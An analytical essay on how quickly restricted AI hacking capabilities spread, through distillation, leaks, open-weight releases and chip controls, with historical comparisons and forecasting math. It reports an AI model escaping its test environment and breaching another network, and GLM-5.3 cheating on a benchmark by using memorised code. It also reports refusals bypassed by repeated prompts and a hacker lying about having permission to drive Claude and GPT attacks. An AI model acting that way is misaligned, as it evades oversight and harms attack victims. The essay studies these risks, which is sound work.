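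They are also a biased sample, because a problem that only one company solves isn't reported as a coincidence. A better measure would be the share of one company's results that the other also obtained within, say, three months. Calculating it would require complete, dated lists of what each company's models had tried and found.

Outsiders have even less evidence about the cryptographic weaknesses that both companies announced on 5 December. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that their researchers had "separately found" weaknesses in recent months, but they are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They don't say whether they found the same weaknesses, or whether either knew of the other's work. Both were in close contact with the American government, which could have unintentionally passed a hint from one to the other. Still, two companies made such discoveries within months of each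 other, so it would be unwise to assume that a third with similar models couldn't. The companies' hurry to change their own encryption fits that view.

Withholding the methods slows anyone who would copy them. But the statement may still help a rival decide where to look, because it reveals that the weaknesses exist, are mathematical and don't affect the newer American standards. The companies could hardly have urged everyone to switch without revealing this.

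### Computing power and chip controls

The cost of independent development limits who can do it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* (2026) points out that only organisations able to spend on OpenAI's scale can reproduce results of this kind. Anyone can check the finished proof for very little money, but finding it took thousands of agents and a model outsiders didn't have. The cost barrier falls as computing gets cheaper and newer models need less of it.

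The American government is trying to limit Chinese developers' access to advanced AI chips. These developers had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), reported from unnamed sources that Moonshot would expect the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely lost access to rented chips abroad.

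Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases would less than double its average lag. By one estimate, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind on general ability when its weights came out. If every Moonshot model started three months behind and the next one followed six months later, the lag would grow from three months to nine between releases and average six. With a year between releases, it would grow from three to fifteen and average nine. A shortage of chips could also make it harder for each new model to start only three months behind.

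Other developers would fill some of the gap. The rule doesn't affect American companies such as Amazon, which also publishes weights. The rule may also matter less for improvements that need no new pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2's pretrained model further, which usually takes fewer chips than pretraining a new one. The forecast about Moonshot applies to a complete loss of access, but the government may grant some of the licences the rule requires.

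### Distillation

A developer can save some of this work by training its model, the student, on the outputs of a better one, the teacher. In the simplest version it collects a large set of prompts, records the teacher's answers, discards the bad ones and trains the student to reproduce the rest. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made up of tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on, training reduces the loss

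*L* = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ln *p*<sub>S</sub>(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

where *p*<sub>S</sub> is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token to which the student gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave a 90% chance adds only 0.11. The student never needs the teacher's weights, so a developer can't prevent distillation just by keeping the model closed.

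To measure the benefit of imitating a stronger model, DeepSeek trained the same small open-weight model, Qwen-32B, in two ways in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One version learned mathematics by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, and solved 47.0% of the problems in a school competition. The other learned from about 800,000 examples produced with the help of R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model, and solved 72.6%, not far below R1's 79.8%. For a model of that size, imitation was both more effective and cheaper than trial and error.

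The student also learns only from the teacher's outputs. Closed developers often hide the model's full reasoning, and a teacher that refuses to write exploits provides no examples of them. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to build exploits with an ordinary prompt, OpenAI's filters blocked every attempt, so a developer using the same kind of prompt would have collected no exploits to train on. The developer could still have copied the teacher's programming and tool-use skills, which hacking also requires, and then trained the student on public hacking exercises.

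American developers say that Chinese companies have distilled their models on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek earlier that month, in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

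If Moonshot used most of its 3.4 million exchanges for training, it had several times as many examples as DeepSeek needed in its experiment. The exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are few by comparison and could hardly explain much of its progress. Anthropic could see what the accounts asked, but not what the companies did with the answers. Some of the exchanges may have been tests of Claude or ordinary programming work, although neither would excuse the false accounts.

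Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* attributes Chinese developers' progress to excellent researchers, substantial computing power and strong pretrained models of their own, as well as to distillation. It argues that distillation shortens the expensive last stretch from a strong pretrained model to a system close to the frontier, and adds that every leading laboratory has benefited from training on the open web. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, invests in AI companies and wants American developers to sell the right to train on their models, so it has an interest in presenting distillation as both valuable and legitimate.

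American developers also copy from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American company, pretrained its Inkling model independently but began the next stage of training with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot's licence allowed this, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit similar use of their models' outputs.

Sequoia doesn't estimate the time saved, and we can't work it out from the measured lag. An open model may be four months behind because its developer spent those months training it on a closed model's outputs, or because the developer started later or had fewer chips. To separate these explanations, a developer would have to train the same pretrained model twice with the same budget, once with the closed model's outputs and once without, and measure how much longer the second version took to reach the same score. DeepSeek ran a similar experiment but reported the difference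 in scores, not in time.

Mythos Preview offers another test of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation, because they could not openly buy its outputs. If they depend on it heavily, their models' progress at building exploits should slow near the level of the best public models; otherwise, their models should pass that level without waiting for a better public model to distill. GLM-5.3 was probably close to the best public models of the spring, which fits either explanation. Its successors will be more informative, unless a public model as good as Mythos Preview is released first.

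Restricting access therefore blocks direct distillation while the restriction lasts. A wider release with safeguards makes some of it possible again, because the developer has to let customers see the model's output on ordinary tasks.

### Leaks, unauthorised use and resale

Unauthorized people can gain access to a model even when its developer limits it to a small group of users. In April, Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without permission since the day Anthropic announced it. They had reached it through the systems of an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for hacking.

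The risk grows with the number of organisations that have access. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, roughly the size of Project Glasswing in April, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 40%. With 200, roughly its size after the June expansion, it is 87%. The 1% is invented, and better vetting could lower it. But a developer that quadruples the number of its partners would have to cut each one's chance of failure to about a quarter to keep the total risk the same.

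Unauthorised use is less serious than theft of the weights, because the developer can end it. Anthropic can close an account, see what its users asked for and apply its filters. A thief with the weights could run the model indefinitely on private machines. In 2023, Meta sent the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. Partners in Project Glasswing use Mythos Preview as a service, so none of them has to hold a copy of the weights.

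Some people resell access to closed models to customers the developer would refuse. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Resale weakens account bans because a reseller can move a banned customer to another account, but the model's refusals and filters still apply to that customer. Anthropic says that resellers supplied much of the access for the distillation it alleged, so better identity checks would slow both distillation and resale to attackers.

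A secret result is easier to steal than a model. The weights of a large model fill many disks, while a new attack on an encryption method may fit in a few pages that a competent person could remember. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to their cryptographic findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but anyone who obtained the findings would not need the models to use them.

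### Repairs that reveal the flaw

Defenders also reveal some of the flaws a withheld model finds by fixing them. Open-source projects often publish corrected code before most users have installed it, and a capable model can work out from the correction what was wrong. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim.

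This is different from matching Mythos Preview, because GLM-5.3 could use the fix to locate the flaw. It is consistent with the evidence that open models still trail at building exploits in general. But an attacker who can exploit flaws that others have found may not need to find any. Restricting Mythos Preview does nothing to stop this, and Project Glasswing may even have given attackers more opportunities by producing so many fixes at once. Mozilla and other projects could reduce the danger by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

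### Safeguards after the weights are public

A developer's filters, monitoring and account bans don't apply to anyone who runs downloaded weights. Only refusal training comes with the weights, and it is weak protection. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model refused a few hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a small number of times.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 carried out every hacking task and every potentially dangerous biology task without refusing. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. Closed models have weaknesses too. FAR.AI, another non-profit, found hundreds of prompts that reliably got around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can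 fix those weaknesses for every user, but Z.ai can't change copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

Defenders benefit from open weights as well. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos considers this overstated because attackers such as ransomware gangs can change their methods in a week, and defenders such as hospitals can't.

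Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit what the model could do. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

Removing the data doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the odds of success were still almost nine times those of the previous model. Removal probably works poorly here because so much of hacking is ordinary programming, which involves reading code, running it and working out why it fails. Moonshot could not remove those skills without ruining the product. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on the missing material, much of which is public. That takes more effort than repeating a refused request, so the removal may still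 deter people with little skill or money.

Z.ai chose to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for a planned two weeks. A delay doesn't change the model, so it helps only if people fix their systems in the meantime. According to a survey that IAPS cites, few operators of industrial control systems install patches even once a month, so most would probably not have installed any during those two weeks.

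The Chinese government could make the wait much longer. Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report that Sequoia Capital cites, but had announced no final policy at the time. Such a rule would keep new Chinese weights from most of the world, but the developers, and presumably the Chinese state, would still have the models.

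## How long past restrictions held

People who disagree about how long a restriction lasted are often dating different events. Four of them are easy to confuse:

1. A rival developer has a closed model that can do the same thing.
2. The original developer sells the capability to the general public, with safeguards.
3. Someone publishes an open-weight model that can do the same thing.
4. Someone does harm that would have been impossible, or far more expensive, without a capability at that level.

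A restriction weakens when a rival's closed model matches the restricted one or the developer releases its model generally with safeguards, and it ends when an open-weight model matches the restricted one. Safety restrictions are meant to prevent harm, but harm is the hardest of these events to put a date on, because victims may not notice an attack or may never learn which model the attacker used.

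These events can come in any order. Someone with a stolen password could do harm before any rival catches up, and some restricted capabilities may never cause harm. The dates also depend on how good a copy has to be to count. Older cases help here because people have had years to test the copies.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019. At first, OpenAI published only a version with 124 million parameters because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

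Others had built models of the same size by then. In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, which they had trained on news articles for about $25,000. At first they gave the largest version only to researchers who applied for it. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had reproduced GPT-2 and would publish his model. He dropped the plan after talking to OpenAI and others, and his own tests then showed the model was only about as good as OpenAI's smallest version.

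On 22 August, 189 days after the announcement, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published OpenGPT-2. The computing cost about $50,000. OpenAI hadn't released its training data, so they rebuilt it from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They compared the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a text surprises a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ln *p*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>))

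Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. OpenGPT-2's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most of the texts, so it was a good copy. Leahy's model had the same number of parameters but was a poor copy.

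By late August, OpenAI was withholding very little. It had published a half-sized version of GPT-2 two days before OpenGPT-2 came out. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the credibility of the half-sized version's texts at 6.72 out of 10, compared with 6.91 for the full model's. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. No large propaganda campaign based on GPT-2 came to light after the full release either, so the nine months of caution probably prevented little harm.

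### GPT-3

GPT-3's restriction lasted much longer. OpenAI described the 175-billion-parameter model on 28 May 2020 and offered it to approved users through a private service the next month. It removed the waiting list in November 2021, almost 18 months after the announcement, and never published the weights.

DeepMind had trained the first rival, a larger language model called Gopher, by December 2020, but did not announce it until a year later. Anyone relying on announcements would have dated the first rivals to 2021, when the Korean company Naver presented HyperCLOVA in May and the Israeli company AI21 Labs put Jurassic-1 on sale in August. A developer can therefore lose exclusive hold of a restricted capability long before anyone outside the industry knows.

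In May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Meta released OPT-175B, an attempt to reproduce it. Researchers had to apply for the weights. BLOOM followed in July, and anyone could download it. An international group of researchers had trained it on a French public supercomputer. OPT-175B did about as well as the original GPT-3 on standard tests, while BLOOM did somewhat worse. In August, Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, the company now known as Z.ai, presented GLM-130B and reported that it beat the original GPT-3 on many English tests. By then OpenAI was selling much better versions of GPT-3 that it had trained to follow instructions.

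In a 2022 study of how large language models spread, Ben Cottier examined what had slowed other developers in building models similar to GPT-3. He counted a model as similar if its developer had trained it to predict text with at least 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations and roughly enough data for its size. Cottier concluded that the main obstacle had been access to computing power, followed by engineering expertise. He also found that most of these developers were extending their own research, using GPT-3's published methods and results as a guide, rather than trying to copy GPT-3 exactly.

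A rough calculation shows why computing power mattered so much. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Meta's engineers got about 1.47 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second out of each of their Nvidia A100 chips, so a run of the same size needs

3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> / (1.47 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 3,600) ≈ 593,000 chip-hours

Meta could have finished training in 25 days on 992 chips if nothing had gone wrong, but hardware failures and restarts stretched the work to about two months. At $2 per chip-hour, 25 days of training would cost about $1.2 million, 24 times as much as OpenGPT-2. That estimate excludes staff, failed experiments and interruptions. In 2020, few organisations had that many suitable chips or people who could keep them working on one model.

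In March 2022 OpenAI wrote that it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, and that its worries about propaganda had led it to underestimate more ordinary abuses, such as spam for dubious medical products. This misuse happened on OpenAI's own service before Meta released its copy. Spammers don't need a model as good as GPT-3, so it is doubtful whether this counts as harm from a model at that level.

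### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins bound to other molecules, including drugs and DNA. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 but withheld the code and weights. Researchers could use a free server for non-commercial work, with a daily limit and a short list of small molecules. DeepMind had consulted experts on biological risks, but it also wanted to protect Isomorphic's drug business. Hundreds of scientists protested that they couldn't check the results, and DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It did so on 11 November, 187 days after publication, and gave academics the weights on request.

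Baidu had already described a copy of AlphaFold 3, called HelixFold3, at the end of August. On 9 September, 124 days after the *Nature* paper, the start-up Chai Discovery released another, Chai-1, with weights that anyone could use non-commercially. On PoseBusters, a test in which a model must place a drug-like molecule close to its true position in a protein, Chai-1 succeeded 77% of the time and AlphaFold 3 76%. The test has 428 cases, so the difference is about four cases, too few to show that either model is better. In FoldBench, a broader comparison from 2025, AlphaFold 3 was still ahead on most kinds of structure.

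Chai Discovery trained its model on 128 A100 chips for about 30 days, or 92,000 chip-hours, which would cost $184,000 at the price used above. It also had help that imitators of a commercial language model rarely get, because the *Nature* paper set out the algorithms step by step and the main collection of known protein structures is public.

On 17 November, 193 days after the restriction began, a team at MIT released Boltz-1, which companies could also download and use for any purpose. The restriction lasted four months for university laboratories and more than six for drug companies that wanted to run their own copy. Nobody is known to have used either model for harm.

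### Closed models after Mythos Preview

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was better than Mythos Preview at exploiting the Linux kernel but far worse at exploiting browsers. Anthropic's lead therefore arguably ended that day for Linux kernel exploits, but not for browser exploits.

GPT-5.6 Sol closed most of the remaining gap. On 26 June, 80 days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI called it competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, based on OpenAI's own test, and general sales began in July. Z.ai, which had no reason to favor OpenAI, later published results in which GPT-5.6 Sol still beat Z.ai's new model on ExploitBench, Axios reported. A rival's closed model had therefore probably matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits within three months.

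Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public in June. Axios compares Z.ai's results on the CyberGym benchmark with Fable 5's, while eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* names Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview, in what appears to be the same comparison. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 probably perform alike when no safeguard intervenes, and Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview. If so, Anthropic was selling the underlying capability to the public in less than three months.

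How much Fable 5's release helped attackers depends on its safeguards. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests and never worked against the safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic and were testing its products, and their result doesn't cover what a patient attacker might try. But if it holds for most attackers, Fable 5 helped them much less than it helped ordinary programmers.

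### Has an open-weight model caught up?

Claims that an open-weight model had caught up began in June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cited tests by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, in which GLM-5.2 was on par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding flaws. Mythos Preview had stood out for a different skill. CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 later scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 was still far behind Mythos Preview.

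GLM-5.3 is a much more serious candidate. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and released it as open weights later that month. The table combines results from several testers. Z.ai published the figures in the first three rows, both for its own model and for Mythos 5.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, crashing programs with known flaws | 84.5% | not compared | 83.8% |
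| ExploitBench, exploits for V8 | 54.4% | 57.2% (CAISI) | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, exploits for 898 flaws | 130 in six hours each | 157 in two hours each | 247 in six hours each |
| CyScenarioBench, multi-stage attacks | at most 23% of runs | 29.2% of runs | 36.7% of runs |

GLM-5.3 scored almost as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but the two scores come from different testers, and Z.ai's set-up for GLM-5.3 was probably more generous. GLM-5.3's score is also higher than one would guess from Z.ai's statement that it had more than doubled GLM-5.2's results. Epoch AI calls Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview, yet a rise from Mythos Preview's 57.2% to the 78.0% Z.ai reported for Mythos 5 would multiply the odds of earning each point by more than two and a half. Mythos Preview might well have scored around 70% in Z.ai's set-up. Comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5 is safer because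 both figures come from Z.ai, and on those figures Mythos 5's odds of earning each point are three times GLM-5.3's.

The ExploitGym row also suggests that GLM-5.3 was still behind. It built fewer exploits than Mythos Preview had in the spring, even with three times as long for each flaw.

Irregular, a security company, designed CyScenarioBench, in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once. Epoch AI's figures for the Claude models are shares of all runs, so the two can't be compared directly. They do allow an upper limit. If *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of successful runs in scenario *i*, ten of the 13 shares are zero and none of the others can exceed 1, so

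(*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *r*<sub>13</sub>) / 13 ≤ 3/13 ≈ 23%

Even if GLM-5.3 had succeeded on every attempt at the three scenarios it could complete, it would have scored below Mythos Preview's 29.2%, assuming Irregular used the same scenarios for both models and ran each equally often. GLM-5.3's actual result was still the best Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

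The ability to discover flaws is harder to judge. Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 flaws that it says it identified in 269 open-source projects, four months after Anthropic claimed to have found thousands. But the count shows little without Z.ai's budget and false-alarm rate. Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model reached its answer partly by using code it had reconstructed from memory. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by noticing what has changed, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code in this way too.

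### Equal to Mythos Preview, or good enough?

Some well-informed people nevertheless thought the restriction was over. Fasano and colleagues wrote on 29 September that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Abdullahi was more cautious in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (2026). In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, quotes his earlier judgement that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold "by all measures". But in October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with closed models released before Mythos Preview.

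Much of this disagreement is about what counts as matching Mythos Preview. Anthropic described it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. A later model could do the same but succeed less often, or on easier targets. Anthropic has an interest in making a Chinese rival that lacks safeguards look dangerous, but also in making its own models look unmatched, so its admission about the rival deserves some weight.

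The best evidence that GLM-5.3 is good enough for serious attacks is the experiment on Firefox reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). For each version, the model had up to 48 hours to write a working exploit from fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users. It succeeded on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, once in only 12 hours, at a price of $1,000 per release. Developing and testing the set-up had cost over $100,000, which an attacker would also have to pay in some form.

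The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired on 27 October. GLM-5.3 had to get past the browser's normal protections to read a file on the victim's computer. Its task was harder than Mythos Preview's in Anthropic's April test on Firefox because that test didn't include the process sandbox, but easier because GLM-5.3 could use the fixes to work out where to look. The same approach failed on Chrome after about another $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

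Kimi K3.1 Pro may be that model. Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, 211 days after the Mythos announcement, and Ament and colleagues thought from early benchmark data that it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 33% on Moonshot's own hacking test and 32% when CAISI tested it on ExploitBench. If the two tests are about equally hard, K3.1 Pro's 81% on Moonshot's test would put it well above Mythos Preview's 57.2% on ExploitBench, but a developer's own score isn't enough to confirm this.

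An open-weight model has probably passed Mythos Preview in general ability. Raschka put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier. That means it matched closed models from late July or early August, depending on whether the 93 days are counted back from the start of sales or the release of the weights. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released stronger general models than they had in April. But Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and the evidence on whether an open-weight model had matched that was still incomplete in early December. If the restriction counts as holding until an open-weight model equalled Mythos Preview at hacking, it outlasted GLM-5.3 and either ended on 4 November, after seven months, or was still holding on 5 December, after almost eight.

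### The attacks of autumn 2026

Criminals could already use AI for attacks without any of these models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes how a hacker of modest skill broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025. The security firm OALABS obtained his working files. His instructions were often vague, and Claude researched the targets, wrote the attack code and collected the data. He told the models that he had permission to test the systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine.

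Uren thinks the same man could now manage with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally, because ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model. He concludes that governments should work on better security instead of trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors. The first point is well supported for poorly defended companies, but restrictions could still hinder attacks on well-defended targets, where the attacker may need a new exploit.

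Booz Allen lists several more ambitious operations. In autumn 2025, months before Mythos Preview existed, Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself. In mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese state hackers reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. The July breach at Hugging Face comes closest to harm at the level of Mythos Preview. According to Booz Allen, an AI model found previously unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another company's working network. This was a test that went wrong, so it is evidence of the danger of developing such models but not of how quickly they spread to criminals.

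On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but used no new methods, and it thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. So few of these attackers needed what Anthropic was restricting. The timing of the rise fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August, but it also fits several other changes, including better tools for running agents and the general fall in prices.

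"Black October" refers to a burst of critical vulnerability disclosures in the second half of the month, including one called PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. A disclosure means that somebody has reported a flaw, and often that a repair exists. Defenders with restricted models may have found many of these flaws, and the repairs may then have helped attackers, as in the Firefox experiment. Lambert also mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at the end of October, but exchanges lost money to hackers long before AI could help.

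Earlier that autumn, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked as open weights in April. Prominent commentators had predicted disaster or chaos in April, but when Lambert made his argument, GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month and little had changed. After the October disclosures he largely stood by his view, but nervously, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent adjustment.

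His argument has two weak points. First, if GLM-5.3 is still well short of Mythos Preview, the first weeks after its release show little about what the stronger model would have done. Second, attackers who got GLM-5.3 in late August faced software that defenders had been repairing since April with Mythos Preview's help. A leak in April would have given both sides the model while nearly all the flaws it had found were still unfixed. Events in the autumn do count against the most dramatic forecasts about open-weight models as good as GLM-5.3, at least so far.

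By early December, no publicly known attack had clearly required a model as good as Mythos Preview. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because model-written exploits look much like human-written ones, and victims of the best attacks are the least likely to notice them.

### The cases compared

The table also includes two cases from earlier sections: OpenAI's o1-preview and the withheld models that reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. All times are measured from the first announcement.

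| Case | Closed rival | General release | Open-weight match | Harm at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 3 months (Grover, news only) | 9 months | 6 months (OpenGPT-2) | none reported |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 7 months, in secret (Gopher); 14 months on sale (Jurassic-1) | 18 months | 23 months, on application (OPT-175B); 25 months, weaker (BLOOM) | spam and similar abuse, on OpenAI's own service |
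| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | the first good copies were open | limited server at once; weights for academics after 6 months | 4 months (Chai-1); 6 months for commercial use (Boltz-1) | none reported |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 2 months, in mathematics (DeepSeek's R1-Lite) | at once | 4 months (R1) | none reported |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 2 days | 2 weeks, a weaker version | 4 months (DeepSeekMath-V2) | none reported |
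| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 16 days in part (GPT-5.5); under 3 months (GPT-5.6 Sol) | under 3 months, with safeguards (Fable 5) | 7 months if Kimi K3.1 Pro qualifies; otherwise none after almost 8 | none confirmed |

Apart from AlphaFold 3, every model had a closed rival before it had an open-weight one, and every good open copy took at least about four months. The copies that arrived in four to six months were either cheap to train or came from developers who already had a strong model to build on. An open-weight match for GPT-3 took two years because hardly anyone had the chips to train one. Secrecy about methods seems to have mattered less than cost. OpenAI and DeepMind published a good deal about how GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 3 worked, while OpenAI revealed little about o1-preview, which an open-weight model still matched in only four months.

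The developers' reasons for holding back differed too. OpenAI worried about misuse of GPT-2, while DeepMind was partly protecting a business. OpenAI sold o1-preview from the first day and hid only its full reasoning. Mythos Preview is the only case where the delay had an obvious use, because defenders could fix the flaws the model found before attackers had anything as capable. No one could have used the delay in releasing GPT-2 to protect the public from fake news in the same way.

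These are also the cases people remember, partly because somebody reproduced the model. A withheld model that nobody tried to reproduce would have stayed exclusive for longer, and there would be no reproduction date for the table.

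## Estimating how long a new restriction will hold

Open-weight models took between four months and about two years to match the earlier models. That range is too wide for an organisation that heard about Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had to decide how quickly to repair its software. A forecaster can narrow it, and produce something that others can score later, in six steps:

1. Name the capability and a test for it. Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in building exploits, so a suitable test is ExploitBench, and the mark to reach is the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview.
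2. Name the end point. Here it is the day on which anyone can download an open-weight model that reaches that mark in the same tester's set-up. Someone who worries more about a hostile state than about criminals should use a rival's closed model instead, which usually comes earlier.
3. Collect comparable cases, including those in which nobody has matched the model yet.
4. Estimate how far the new model is ahead of the trend, and decide how much of that lead to add to the usual lag.
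5. State a range and a probability.
6. Write down in advance what would change the forecast.

### What the past cases suggest

Three of the six past cases had an open-weight match after about four months. GPT-2 had one after six months and GPT-3 after 25, counting BLOOM as a match. Mythos Preview still had no confirmed match after almost eight months.

Dropping unfinished cases, such as Mythos Preview, makes the estimate too short. Without Mythos Preview, the average is 8.6 months, and only one of the other five cases took more than seven. In April 2022, GPT-2 was the only finished case, so a forecaster who ignored GPT-3 would have predicted six months for the next restriction, although GPT-3 had by then gone unmatched for almost two years.

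The Kaplan–Meier method keeps the unfinished cases in. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It estimates *S*(*t*), the share of cases that last longer than *t*:

*S*(*t*) = Π<sub>*t<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *t*</sub> (1 − *d<sub>i</sub>*/*n<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* is the number of cases that ended at time *t<sub>i</sub>*, and *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number still running just before then. At four months three of the six cases ended, which leaves 1/2. At six months one of the remaining three ended, which leaves 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The estimated chance that a model stays unmatched for more than seven months is therefore 33%, compared with 20% without Mythos Preview. Including Mythos Preview also raises the average, which is the area under the curve, from 8.6 months to 11.3.

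Six cases are enough for only a rough check, and GPT-3 accounts for most of the average. Recent measurements of hacking ability are a better guide to 2026.

### Adding the lead to the lag

Two numbers from the Cyber-ECI, Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, are enough for a simple estimate. In October, the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview had been about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend.

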